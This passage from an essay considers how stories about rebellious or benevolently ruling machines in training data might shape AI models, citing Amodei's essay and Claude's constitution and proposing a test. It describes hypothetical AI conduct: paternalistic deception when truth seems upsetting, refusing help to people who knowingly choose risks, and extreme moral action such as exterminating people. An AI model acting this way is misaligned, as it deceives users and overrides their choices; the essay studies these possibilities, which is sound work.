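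Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that models learn from many stories in which AIs rebel, and that these could shape their expectations about their own behaviour. He also worries that a model might take a moral idea it has read about to an extreme, for example by deciding to exterminate people because they eat animals. The watchbirds move partway towards that conclusion when they reach the slaughterhouse. In Claude's constitution, also published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model that it is a new kind of entity and needn't resemble the AIs in stories.

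None of these experiments isolates the effect of stories about peace-enforcing machines. The novels can make up only a tiny part of a model's training data. If *Colossus* runs to about 80,000 words and a model trains on ten trillion, the book is less than one part in a hundred million. Reviews, summaries and arguments about Skynet add much more, but still make up a far smaller share than the invented documents did in the researchers' experiments.

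Stories of benevolent rule might teach an AI model a different lesson from stories of revolt. A model that had learned from *R.U.R.* or *The Terminator* that AIs turn on people would be hostile, and its makers would be looking for hostility. One that had absorbed Susan Calvin's argument in "The Evitable Conflict" might be polite and helpful, and mislead people only when it judged that the truth would upset them. Researchers could test for this by training one model on each kind of story, then asking both to help someone who has knowingly chosen a risk. The model trained on benevolent rule might refuse more often. It might equally have taken Underhill's enforced idleness in "With Folded Hands" as a warning, and let people take their own risks.
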